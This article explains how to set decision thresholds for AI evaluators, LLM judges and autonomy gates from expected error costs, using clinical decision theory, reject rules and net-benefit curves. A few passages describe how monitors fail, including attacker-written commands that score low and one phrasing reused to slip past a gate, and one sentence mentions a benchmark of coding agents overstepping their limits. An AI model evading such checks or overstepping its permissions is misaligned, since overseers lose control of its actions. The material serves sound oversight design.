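# Setting Decision Thresholds for AI Evaluators from Expected Costs

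## How AI evaluators turn scores into decisions

An AI evaluator is a model or classifier that judges the quality of another AI system's output, the safety of an action the system is about to take, or whether the system is fit for release. Developers use evaluators because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce, and because a person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day soon stops looking closely. Most evaluators produce a score. Someone then has to choose a threshold, which is the score at which the decision changes, for example from passing an answer to failing it, from allowing an action to blocking it, or from releasing a model to withholding it.

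An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked six chatbots the same 80 questions, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 read the answers in pairs and pick the better one or declare a tie. They also had 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge pairs of answers, to compare their verdicts with GPT-4's.

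Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission classifier that decides in the user's place. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that go beyond what the user authorised. A check that decides whether an agent may act without a person's approval is an autonomy gate.

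In a release evaluation, a developer tests a whole model before launch for dangerous abilities, harmful replies or goals of its own. LLM judges may do part of the grading. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), for instance, tested three LLM judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The judges checked each reply against seven criteria, such as whether it validates a delusion. Results like these are part of the evidence, and people must decide whether that evidence is good enough.

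### Three thresholds under one name

The word "threshold" covers three choices in this work. A case threshold is the score at which the evaluator flags one answer or one action. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write it as a rule in which the classifier returns "positive" when the score of case x, s(x), meets or exceeds the threshold t (s(x) ≥ t), and "negative" otherwise. Positive here always means harmful or faulty. Raising t produces fewer flags, and so fewer false alarms and more misses.

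A qualifying standard is a threshold that the evaluator itself must meet before anyone relies on it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the human consensus, and 36 did. Its agreement with the annotators then had to be no more than one standard deviation below their agreement with one another, and 27 judges passed. In the same analysis, 18 judges pass if the limit is half a standard deviation and 33 pass if it is 1.96, the usual limit for statistical significance, so the result for 15 judges depends on which of these limits is used.

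A qualifying standard can be based on human performance rather than a round number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested whether the permission classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

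The release threshold is the evidence a developer requires before releasing a system. When Anthropic made the classifier the default for most subscribers in August 2026, it cited that study, attacks by outside testers and an analysis of real sessions. Anthropic was releasing a feature rather than a model, but both kinds of release involve a yes-or-no decision based on several kinds of evidence rather than a single score.

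These choices can go wrong independently. An excellent evaluator can find serious problems in a model, and a developer can release a model based on scores from an evaluator nobody has checked. A team may also wrongly assume that its judge's 85% agreement with people settles how suspicious a command must look before the gate blocks it, when that figure only describes the judge at the case threshold the team happened to use.

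### Counting the errors in 1,000 cases

Suppose an evaluator classifies 1,000 cases, of which 200 are harmful. Two kinds of case and two possible verdicts give four outcomes. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Evaluator flags the case | Evaluator passes the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 hits | 20 misses | 200 |
| Acceptable | 40 false alarms | 760 correct passes | 800 |
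| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the evaluator fails to flag, 20 of 200, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, 40 of 800, or 5%. A person who has to deal with the flags will care more about precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right, 180 of 220, or 82%. People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate, but in this table 18% of flags are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%.

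If harmful cases become ten times rarer, at 20 in 1,000, the same evaluator catches 18 of them and misses 2. It also flags 5% of the 980 acceptable cases, which makes 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are now correct. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are unchanged, but a reviewer who used to find a real problem behind four in five flags now finds one behind roughly one in four.

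The change barely shows in overall accuracy, which is 94% in the first case and 94.9% in the second. An evaluator that never flagged anything would reach 98% in the second case.

Researchers tend to stock test sets with more bad cases than occur in real use, because a random sample would contain too few failures to study. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) checked its LLM evaluator against a person on 120 explanations from judges, 78 of which the evaluator had rejected. The paper warns that its agreement figure reflects this skewed mix. Similarly, the share of flags that are correct on such a set holds only at that set's base rate of bad cases.

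### Calibration and the ROC curve

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out to be harmful. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes estimating a probability from deciding how to act on it. In its example, a forecast estimates the chance of rain, and a threshold determines whether that chance is high enough to take an umbrella. With calibrated scores, a user can base such decisions on real probabilities. If the scores are uncalibrated, the user knows only that a case scored 20% ranks above those scored 10%.

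The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an evaluator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The evaluator in the table is at one point on its curve, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Lowering its threshold would raise both rates.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. It also doesn't determine which point on the curve to use. Anthropic faced this kind of choice with its permission classifier. The fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a small set from real sessions, while the full two-stage version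 blocks 0.4% and misses 17%. Choosing between them requires deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

### Where the usual cutoffs come from

Many people skip weighing the costs of errors and use a threshold that others already use. For single cases, the most common threshold is a probability of 0.5, partly because it is the default in software. scikit-learn predicts "positive" whenever the estimated probability exceeds 0.5, a rule its manual describes as "hard-coded" and unsuitable for most uses. The manual gives the example of an insurance company whose best threshold was about 0.02. Reporting accuracy also encourages the use of 0.5, because accuracy counts every error equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at the two that do not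 specialise in health.

An evaluation team might use a p-value to judge whether a new model really fails less often than the old one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming there is no real effect. *Null hypothesis significance testing* traces the rule that p must fall below 0.05 to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who noted in 1925 that this level corresponds to nearly two standard deviations and called it "convenient" as a limit. Fisher was restating earlier habits. According to *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance*, statisticians had been moving toward conventional levels since about 1900. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* recounts that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who built the rival theory of hypothesis tests, held that the choice of error rates "must be left to the investigator".

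LLM judges are usually qualified by how well they agree with people. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the simplest formula, the share of cases on which the judge and a person reach the same verdict. The 80% minimum predates LLM judges. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on a laboratory study, cites the methodologist McHugh as saying that many sources recommend it. In AI, the figure became more influential when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. They presented this as a finding, not a minimum standard, and it depends on whether ties are counted. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 matched people in 85% of cases and people matched each other in 81% when ties were excluded, but these figures drop to 66% and 63% when ties are included. Agreement also rose from 70% to nearly 100% as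 the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened, so 80% is easy to reach on a test that pairs chatbots of very different quality.

Cohen's kappa tries to correct for agreement by luck. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

The labels people attach to kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted the same patients by how likely each was to have multiple sclerosis. They called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". McHugh later proposed stricter labels.

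| Kappa (edges differ by 0.01) | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

Papers still use the 1977 labels for kappa. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* reports a kappa of 0.826 for its evaluator and labels it "substantial to almost perfect", but concedes that the human annotator could see the evaluator's verdicts, which probably inflated the number. The psychosis study had three judges, and it calls their kappas of 0.75 and 0.68 substantial and the third, 0.56, moderate. On McHugh's scale, the first two are moderate and the third is weak. The minimum acceptable kappa also varies. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60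 as an industry standard and adds in a footnote that many texts recommend 0.80.

Kappa also depends on the base rate. If the true labels in the table above are treated as a person's verdicts, the evaluator's kappa is 0.82, or "almost perfect". If harmful cases were ten times rarer, the same error rates would give a kappa just under 0.40, or "fair". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports an extreme case. Violations were so rare on some measures that a few disagreements pushed kappa to zero or below, although judges and people agreed on most runs. One study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, so its judge meets the 80% convention for agreement but just misses the 0.60 convention for kappa.

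An AUC of 0.8 has the weakest basis of these numbers. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) found that the usual thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have "no clear origin" beyond a preference for round numbers, and that authors disagree on whether to call 0.8 "good" or "excellent". Among 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts, they found more than expected just above those thresholds and fewer than expected just below, which suggests that some researchers reworked their analyses until their AUC passed a threshold.

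An error-rate budget is a fixed limit on one kind of error, such as a 1% ceiling on false alarms. It resembles a significance level, which caps how often a test raises an alarm when nothing is there. In the second version of the 1,000 cases, a 1% budget would allow 9 false alarms instead of 49. To meet it, the evaluator's owner would have to raise the case threshold and accept however many misses resulted.

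Most of these cutoffs are set by custom, though an error-rate budget at least specifies which error it limits. A third approach sets the threshold from the relative costs of the two errors. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the evaluator flags a case once its probability of being harmful reaches 1/(1+R). This threshold is 0.5 only when the two errors cost the same.

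## The clinical method: deriving a threshold from harms and benefits

Doctors often have to decide on a treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors treat when the expected benefit to patients with the disease exceeds the expected harm to patients without it. This is equivalent to treating when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1+R), where R is the benefit of treating a patient with the disease divided by the harm of treating one without it.

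In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the conditions under which the rule applies. The patient either has one particular disease or doesn't, and an effective treatment exists. Treatment does limited good to a patient who has the disease and limited harm to one who doesn't. The doctor has to decide whether to treat while still unsure of the diagnosis.

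### Deriving the threshold

Pauker and Kassirer gave each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, label the four utilities like this:

| | Patient is sick | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

Let p be the probability that the patient is sick. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

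Treating: p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2

Not treating: p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

The doctor should treat when treating has the higher expected utility. Putting the terms for the sick on the left and those for the well on the right gives

p·(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)·(U4 − U2)

U1 − U3 is the benefit of treatment, meaning how much better off a sick patient is with it than without it. U4 − U2 is the harm, meaning how much worse off a well patient is with it. So the condition becomes

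p·benefit > (1 − p)·harm

p·benefit + p·harm > harm

p > harm / (harm + benefit)

The right-hand side is the threshold t. Dividing top and bottom by the harm turns it into 1/(1 + benefit/harm), so only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. A doctor who can't quantify either may still be able to judge that the treatment helps sick patients about eight times as much as it harms healthy ones.

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) works through a case with that ratio. A patient may have a blood clot in a deep vein, and the treatment is a blood thinner. An untreated clot kills 10% of patients in the short term, and treatment cuts this to 2%, a benefit of 8 percentage points. In patients without a clot, the drug causes fatal bleeding in 1%. The threshold probability of a clot is therefore 1/(1+8), or 11.1%. At this threshold, the patient has a 1.1% chance of dying with or without treatment.

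Habbema also shows what to do if the ratio is uncertain. A doctor who is confident only that it lies between 5 and 15 gets a threshold between about 6% and 16%. Patients whose probability falls outside that range get the same decision whatever the exact ratio. For those inside it, the calculation gives no clear answer, and Habbema suggests giving more weight to considerations other than short-term mortality.

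### The same rule for an evaluator

For an evaluator, acting means flagging a case. The benefit of flagging a harmful case is the cost of the miss it prevents, and the harm of flagging an acceptable case is the cost of a false alarm. Substituting these gives

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1/(1 + R)

| Cost ratio R | Threshold t | False alarms worth accepting to prevent one miss |
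|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 100 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should flag a case that is 98% likely to be fine. The threshold applies to the least suspicious case worth flagging, and most flagged cases will score higher, so it doesn't follow that 98% of flags will be wrong.

The base rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the threshold stays the same if harmful cases become ten times rarer. The scores should fall, because each case is now less likely to be harmful, and an evaluator whose scores don't adjust will flag too many cases.

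Some costs arise whether or not a flag is right. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* accounts for the price of a treatment by subtracting it from the benefit to the sick and adding it to the harm to the well. The same adjustment applies to interruptions by an autonomy gate. Suppose a bad edit costs 20 to undo and any block costs 10 in lost time. Blocking the bad edit saves only 10, so R is 1 rather than 2, and the threshold is 50% rather than 33%. When a miss costs thousands, the correction barely changes the threshold.

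### Adding a third action

Doctors can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds this option by replacing the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treats at once if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and orders the test and follows its result if it is between them.

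Habbema extends the blood-clot example by adding a test. Venography, an X-ray of the veins, shows almost for certain whether there is a clot, but it kills 0.2% of patients. For a patient who would otherwise go untreated, the test is worth its risk when the probability of a clot times the 8% benefit exceeds 0.2%, so the probability must be above 2.5%. For a patient who would otherwise get the drug, the test is worth its risk when the probability of having no clot times the 1% harm exceeds 0.2%, so the probability of a clot must be below 80%. The single cutoff at 11.1% is therefore replaced by a range from 2.5% to 80% in which the test is worth its risk.

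The band for testing depends on the stakes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports thresholds that researchers inferred from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV and suspected tuberculosis. With a rapid genetic test available, the band ran from 8.2% to 97% for a stable hospital patient and from 0.08% to 23% for an unstable one, for whom a delay is more dangerous.

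Chow's reject rule is the counterpart for classifiers. C. K. Chow described it in a 1970 pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, where "reject" means the system declines to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the system should answer "positive" when the probability is above 1 − c, answer "negative" when it is below c, and decline in between. With c = 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

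Chow charged the same for every error. According to Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, later researchers let the two kinds of error cost different amounts, which is the version an autonomy gate needs. Let M be the cost of approving a harmful action, B the cost of blocking an acceptable one and H the cost of a human review. If the reviewer never errs, the expected costs for an action with probability p of being harmful are

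Approve: p·M

Block: (1 − p)·B

Ask: H

Approving has a lower expected loss than asking when p·M < H, so the gate should approve when p is below H/M. Blocking has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p)·B < H, so the gate should block when p is above 1 − H/B. It should ask when p is between these two thresholds.

If M = 1,000, B = 10 and H = 1, the gate approves below 0.1%, blocks above 90%, and sends everything else to a person.

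| Probability of harm | Cost of approving | Cost of blocking | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1 | Approve |
| 0.5% | 5 | 9.95 | 1 | Ask |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1 | Ask |
| 95% | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

Without a reviewer, the gate would have to block every action with more than a 0.99% chance of being harmful, including the one at 5%. That action is very likely harmless, and a person can check it for a tenth of the cost of a wrong block.

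Hu's condition for asking to be worthwhile is H < MB/(M + B), where H is the cost of a review. The limit is 9.9 in this example. Approving and blocking both have an expected cost of 9.9 at the threshold of 0.99%, and at any other probability the better of the two costs less, so a review that costs more than 9.9 is never worthwhile. At H = 5, asking is the best choice for probabilities between 0.5% and 50%.

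Each threshold depends on only one of the two error costs. If a miss became ten times worse, the approval threshold would fall to 0.01%, but the blocking threshold would stay at 90%. The reviewer in this model catches every harmful action, so the severity of a miss matters only for actions that nobody reviews. If the reviewer sometimes erred, both thresholds would depend on both costs.

Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, applies Chow's rule to a specialised AI agent that either does a task or escalates it. Suppose doing a safe task within the agent's competence earns 1, doing a dangerous task outside it costs 1,000, and escalating any task costs 1. Escalating a safe task then loses 2, the escalation cost plus the forgone gain, while escalating a dangerous one saves 999. By the clinical formula, the agent should escalate when the probability of danger exceeds 2/(2 + 999), or about 0.2%.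 If the loss from a dangerous task rises to 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. Qian calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and considers a system badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

All these rules send a case to a person because its score is in the middle. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). They distinguish it from novelty rejection, in which a system declines a case because it is too unlike the training data. An unfamiliar command, or one that an attacker has written to mislead the evaluator, might score 0.01% and pass through the gate. Catching it requires a separate check for unfamiliarity, which can run before the evaluator scores it.

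### Net benefit

The threshold determines how to act on a given probability, but not whether a model's probabilities are good enough to use or which of two models would lead to better decisions. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis to answer the latter two questions. Its central measure is net benefit.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, start from the total value of treating the patients whom a model picks out. Each true positive gains the benefit of treatment, and each false positive suffers the harm. Dividing the total by the number of patients, n, and by the benefit leaves

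net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × harm/benefit

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. At the threshold, harm/benefit equals t/(1 − t), so

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The threshold therefore determines both which patients count as positive and how many false positives cancel out one true positive. At t = 10%, each false positive has a weight of 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one.

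*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) shows how one might arrive at a 10% threshold for taking a biopsy from a man who may have high-grade prostate cancer. In its example, a man without such cancer has a utility of 1 if he is not biopsied and 0.95 if he is, so the harm of an unnecessary biopsy is 0.05. A man with such cancer has a utility of 0.8 if it is found and 0.35 if it is missed, so the benefit of finding it is 0.45. The threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%.

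A traditional decision analysis would use the four utilities directly. In that example, biopsying every man has an expected utility of 0.9161 and biopsying none has 0.8529. The difference, 0.0632, divided by the 0.45 benefit of finding a cancer is 0.14, which is also the net benefit of biopsying everyone at t = 10%. Net benefit is the gain in expected utility over biopsying none, measured in cancers found per patient. The two methods agree only when the threshold matches the utilities. At a 25% cutoff, which doesn't match them, one of the risk models has a higher net benefit than biopsying every man but a lower expected utility.

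Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer and t is 10%. Biopsying everyone finds all 200 cancers at the price of 800 needless biopsies:

200/1,000 − (800/1,000 × 1/9) = 0.111

A model that selects 580 of the patients, 180 with cancer and 400 without, does better:

180/1,000 − (400/1,000 × 1/9) = 0.136

The difference is 0.024. Compared with biopsying everyone, the model misses 20 cancers per 1,000 patients but spares 400 people a needless biopsy. At nine needless biopsies to one cancer, avoiding those 400 biopsies is worth as much as finding 44 cancers, and subtracting the 20 missed leaves 24. Using the model is therefore worth as much as finding 24 more cancers per 1,000 patients with no additional needless biopsies, or avoiding 220 needless biopsies per 1,000 without missing any cancers.

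Compared with biopsying everyone, using the model saves 20 biopsies for each cancer it misses. Someone who would accept more than 20 needless biopsies to find one cancer (a threshold below 4.8%) should biopsy everyone.

### Decision curves and their two baselines

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table below lists net benefit at different thresholds for the cancer example. The counts stay fixed at 180 true positives and 400 false positives, as if the model were a yes-or-no test. A model that outputs scores would select different patients at each threshold.

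| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Use the model | Biopsy no one | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.184 | 0.172 | 0 | Everyone |
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0 | Model |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0 | Model |
| 20% | 0 | 0.080 | 0 | Model |
| 30% | −0.143 | 0.009 | 0 | Model |
| 40% | −0.333 | −0.087 | 0 | No one |

Models are compared with acting on everyone and acting on no one because neither policy requires a model. A doctor who knew nothing about individual patients would assign each the same probability of cancer, the base rate of 20%, and would biopsy everyone if the threshold were below 20% and no one if it were above. The better of the two baselines is therefore the best possible result without information about individual cases, and a model is useful only where it beats both. The maximum net benefit is 0.2, the base rate, which a model would reach only by finding every cancer with no needless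 biopsies.

An accurate evaluator can fail this test. The evaluator in the 1,000-case table of the first section was 94% accurate, with 180 hits, 20 misses and 40 false alarms. If R is 100, its net benefit is 0.180, but flagging all 1,000 cases has a net benefit of 0.192. The evaluator's 20 misses do as much harm as 2,000 false alarms, which outweighs the benefit of leaving 760 acceptable cases unflagged. Its owner should lower the case threshold or, failing that, flag everything. When harmful cases are ten times rarer, the same evaluator has a higher net benefit than flagging everything, 0.018 compared with 0.010, because it misses only 2 cases and leaves 931 acceptable ones unflagged.

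One of the two models in the prostate comparison, a published risk calculator, had a respectable AUC of 0.735 but underestimated the risk for many men. Using the calculator was worse than biopsying everyone over much of the range of thresholds. The other model's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.774, but its probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies and its net benefit was much higher.

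Researchers often choose a cutoff by maximising the Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried this on data from 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom had died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The index was highest at a cutoff of 0.306. For anyone whose own threshold was much higher or lower, using that cutoff was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. When the cutoff was set to the user's own threshold, the same model did better than both of those policies for thresholds from about 0.15 to 0.5. In general, the index gives the right cutoff only when the threshold derived from harms and benefits equals the base rate. Where 2% of cases are harmful, a developer who maximises the index is assuming, probably without knowing it, that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

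The cost-based threshold also picks out a point on the ROC curve. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that it is the point where the slope of the curve equals

[(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [t / (1 − t)]

For the cancer example this is 4 × 1/9, or 0.44. Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point on the false-alarm rate adds at least 0.44 points to the hit rate.

### Cost curves

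Machine-learning researchers use cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte introduced, for the same purpose. These curves show the expected loss from errors rather than the benefit of correct decisions. In *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, Millard and Flach (2025) compared cost curves with decision curves and found that one type of cost curve, the Brier curve, is nearly the same as a decision curve.

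The horizontal axis of a Brier curve is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of both errors together. This is 1/(1+R), so the axis is the same as on a decision curve. The two costs always add up to 2, which makes a miss cost 2(1 − t) and a false alarm 2t. At t = 10% these are 1.8 and 0.2. In the cancer example, the model's 20 misses and 400 false alarms add up to 116, or 0.116 per patient. Biopsying everyone costs 0.16 per patient and biopsying no one costs 0.36. Millard and Flach give the conversion

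net benefit = base rate − loss / [2(1 − t)]

which returns 0.136 for the model and 0.111 for biopsying everyone. At any single threshold, the two measures always prefer the same model.

Net benefit and Brier loss differ when someone compares gains at different thresholds. Millard and Flach give an example with 100 cases. At a threshold of 0.1, model B catches 10 more positives than model A. At 0.9, it correctly clears 10 more negatives. B avoids the more serious type of error at each threshold, and its advantage in Brier loss is 0.18 at both. Its advantage in net benefit is 0.1 at the 0.1 threshold and 0.9 at the 0.9 threshold, because net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1 while the penalty for a false positive grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. An evaluation team that serves several products with different cost ratios should therefore not compare the heights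 of gaps between decision curves at different thresholds.

A Brier curve also helps to identify why a model's loss is high. The curve shows the loss when the scores are used as they are, with the cutoff equal to t. A second line, the lower envelope, shows the loss with the best possible cutoff at each cost ratio. The gap between the two is the loss due to poor calibration, which a developer can reduce by rescaling the scores without retraining the model. Millard and Flach recommend adding the equivalent line to decision curves.

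Decision curves and cost curves also have different zero points. Zero on a decision curve means acting on no one, which suits a doctor deciding whether to start using a test. Zero on a cost curve means making no errors, which Millard and Flach suggest fits automation, where software replaces people whose judgments count as correct. Many AI evaluators replace human review in this way, although human judgments also contain errors.

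### What the method assumes

The threshold is a probability, so the evaluator's scores have to be calibrated. Suppose R is 10, so the threshold is 9.1%. If cases that score 5% are actually harmful 15% of the time, the evaluator will pass them when it should flag them. Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

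The method also assumes that we know how harmful each error is. In tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found that calculated treatment thresholds are around 2–3%, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%, so even in medicine people dispute how harmful the errors are.

Probability and severity have to stay separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors often define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, and then count that outcome in both the probability and the utilities. An evaluator's owner can make the same mistake by asking an LLM judge to rate how dangerous a command is. That score already includes severity, so applying a threshold based on R counts severity twice. The owner should instead ask how likely the command is to be harmful.

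Net benefit depends on the base rate as well. On a test set stocked with harmful cases, the raw counts give the wrong answer for real use. The developer should take the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from the test set and combine them with the base rate in deployment:

net benefit = base rate × hit rate − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × t/(1 − t)

Finally, the method treats cases as independent and adds up their costs. Suppose an agent splits a job into 100 commands, each with a 0.09% chance of causing damage of 1,000. With a review cost of 1, the gate approves every command, since the expected damage of each is 0.9. The expected damage for the whole job is 90, which a person could prevent by reviewing the whole plan at once, at a cost of 1.

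Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people accept expected-utility methods more readily for whole populations than for individual patients. An evaluator that judges thousands of cases a day is more like a public health programme than a doctor treating one patient, and its average cost should settle near the expected cost if its errors are independent. They are not independent if an attacker finds one phrasing that the evaluator scores too low and uses it a thousand times.

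## What medicine learned about arbitrary cutoffs

Doctors have had a formula for treatment thresholds since 1975, but many researchers who build clinical risk models still choose cutoffs in other ways. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to three mistaken beliefs: that sorting patients into risk groups is more useful than giving each patient a probability, that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data alone, and that the threshold is part of the model. People who build AI evaluators can make the same mistakes, although sorting cases into groups is easier to defend when software has to act at once.

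### Calculating a threshold from the data alone

Wynants and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as an example. In their data, 41% of patients had cancer, and the cutoff with the fewest wrong classifications was 31%.

To derive a cutoff from the consequences instead, they estimated the share of patients who would die or suffer severe harm under each outcome: 95% if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if they find and treat it, 5% if they operate on a benign tumour, and zero if they leave a benign tumour alone. Finding and treating a cancer therefore lowers the risk by 80 percentage points and a needless operation raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%.

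The table below applies their published error rates to 1,000 patients, 410 of whom have cancer. In the last column, each missed cancer counts as 0.80 severe outcomes and each needless operation as 0.05.

| Cutoff | Reason for choosing it | Cancers missed | Needless operations | Severe outcomes caused by errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Harms and benefits | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 31% | Fewest errors | 49 | 89 | 44 |
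| 41% | Equals the base rate | 70 | 71 | 59 |
| 50% | Software default | 98 | 59 | 82 |

The 31% cutoff produces 100 fewer errors than the 6% cutoff but more than twice as many severe outcomes. Avoiding this doesn't require an exact estimate of how many needless operations finding a cancer is worth. If the number were 9 rather than 16, the right cutoff would be 10%, which leads to 19 severe outcomes, only one more than the minimum.

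A cutoff calculated from one dataset also varies with the sample, so it tends to do worse on new patients, especially if the dataset was small. The right cutoff depends on facts that data on patients and their diagnoses don't include. Wynants and colleagues point out that surgery normally requires a higher cutoff than an MRI scan, and that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it.

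All of this applies to evaluators. The same classifier of dangerous commands might add a line to a log in one product and shut down an agent in another. Flagged cases also wait in a queue, where each false alarm delays the review of a real problem. A developer can use labelled commands to measure how often the classifier is wrong at each cutoff, but not to measure the cost of an interruption.

### The cost ratios hidden in common metrics

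Each metric used to choose a cutoff has a cost ratio built in, so picking the cutoff with the best value of that metric doesn't avoid a judgment about costs.

Accuracy treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, so the ratio is 1. Flores and colleagues prove this by writing the expected loss as c times the share of all cases that are false alarms, plus (1 − c) times the share that are misses. If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1/2 and the loss is half the overall error rate. Accuracy is then one minus twice the loss, so maximising accuracy minimises the loss.

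When harmful cases are rare, choosing an evaluator by its accuracy can favour one that finds very few of them. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained three classifiers to detect past misuse of prescription opioids among people who had answered a national survey. The most accurate was right 86.7% of the time but missed 61.5% of the people who had misused opioids. Only 11.7% of the sample had done so, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been right 88.3% of the time.

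The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) is less transparent. Suppose there are n cases and the base rate is P, so that nP cases are harmful and n(1 − P) are acceptable. Then

J = TP/(nP) − FP/[n(1 − P)]

Catching one more harmful case adds 1/(nP) to the index, and one more false alarm subtracts 1/[n(1 − P)]. The number of false alarms that cancel out one extra hit is therefore

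R = [1/(nP)] / [1/(n(1 − P))] = (1 − P)/P

At a base rate of 1%, R is 0.99/0.01, or 99, and the implied threshold, 1/(1 + R), is 1%.

| Base rate | Implied cost ratio R | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/3 | 75% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 25% | 3 | 25% |
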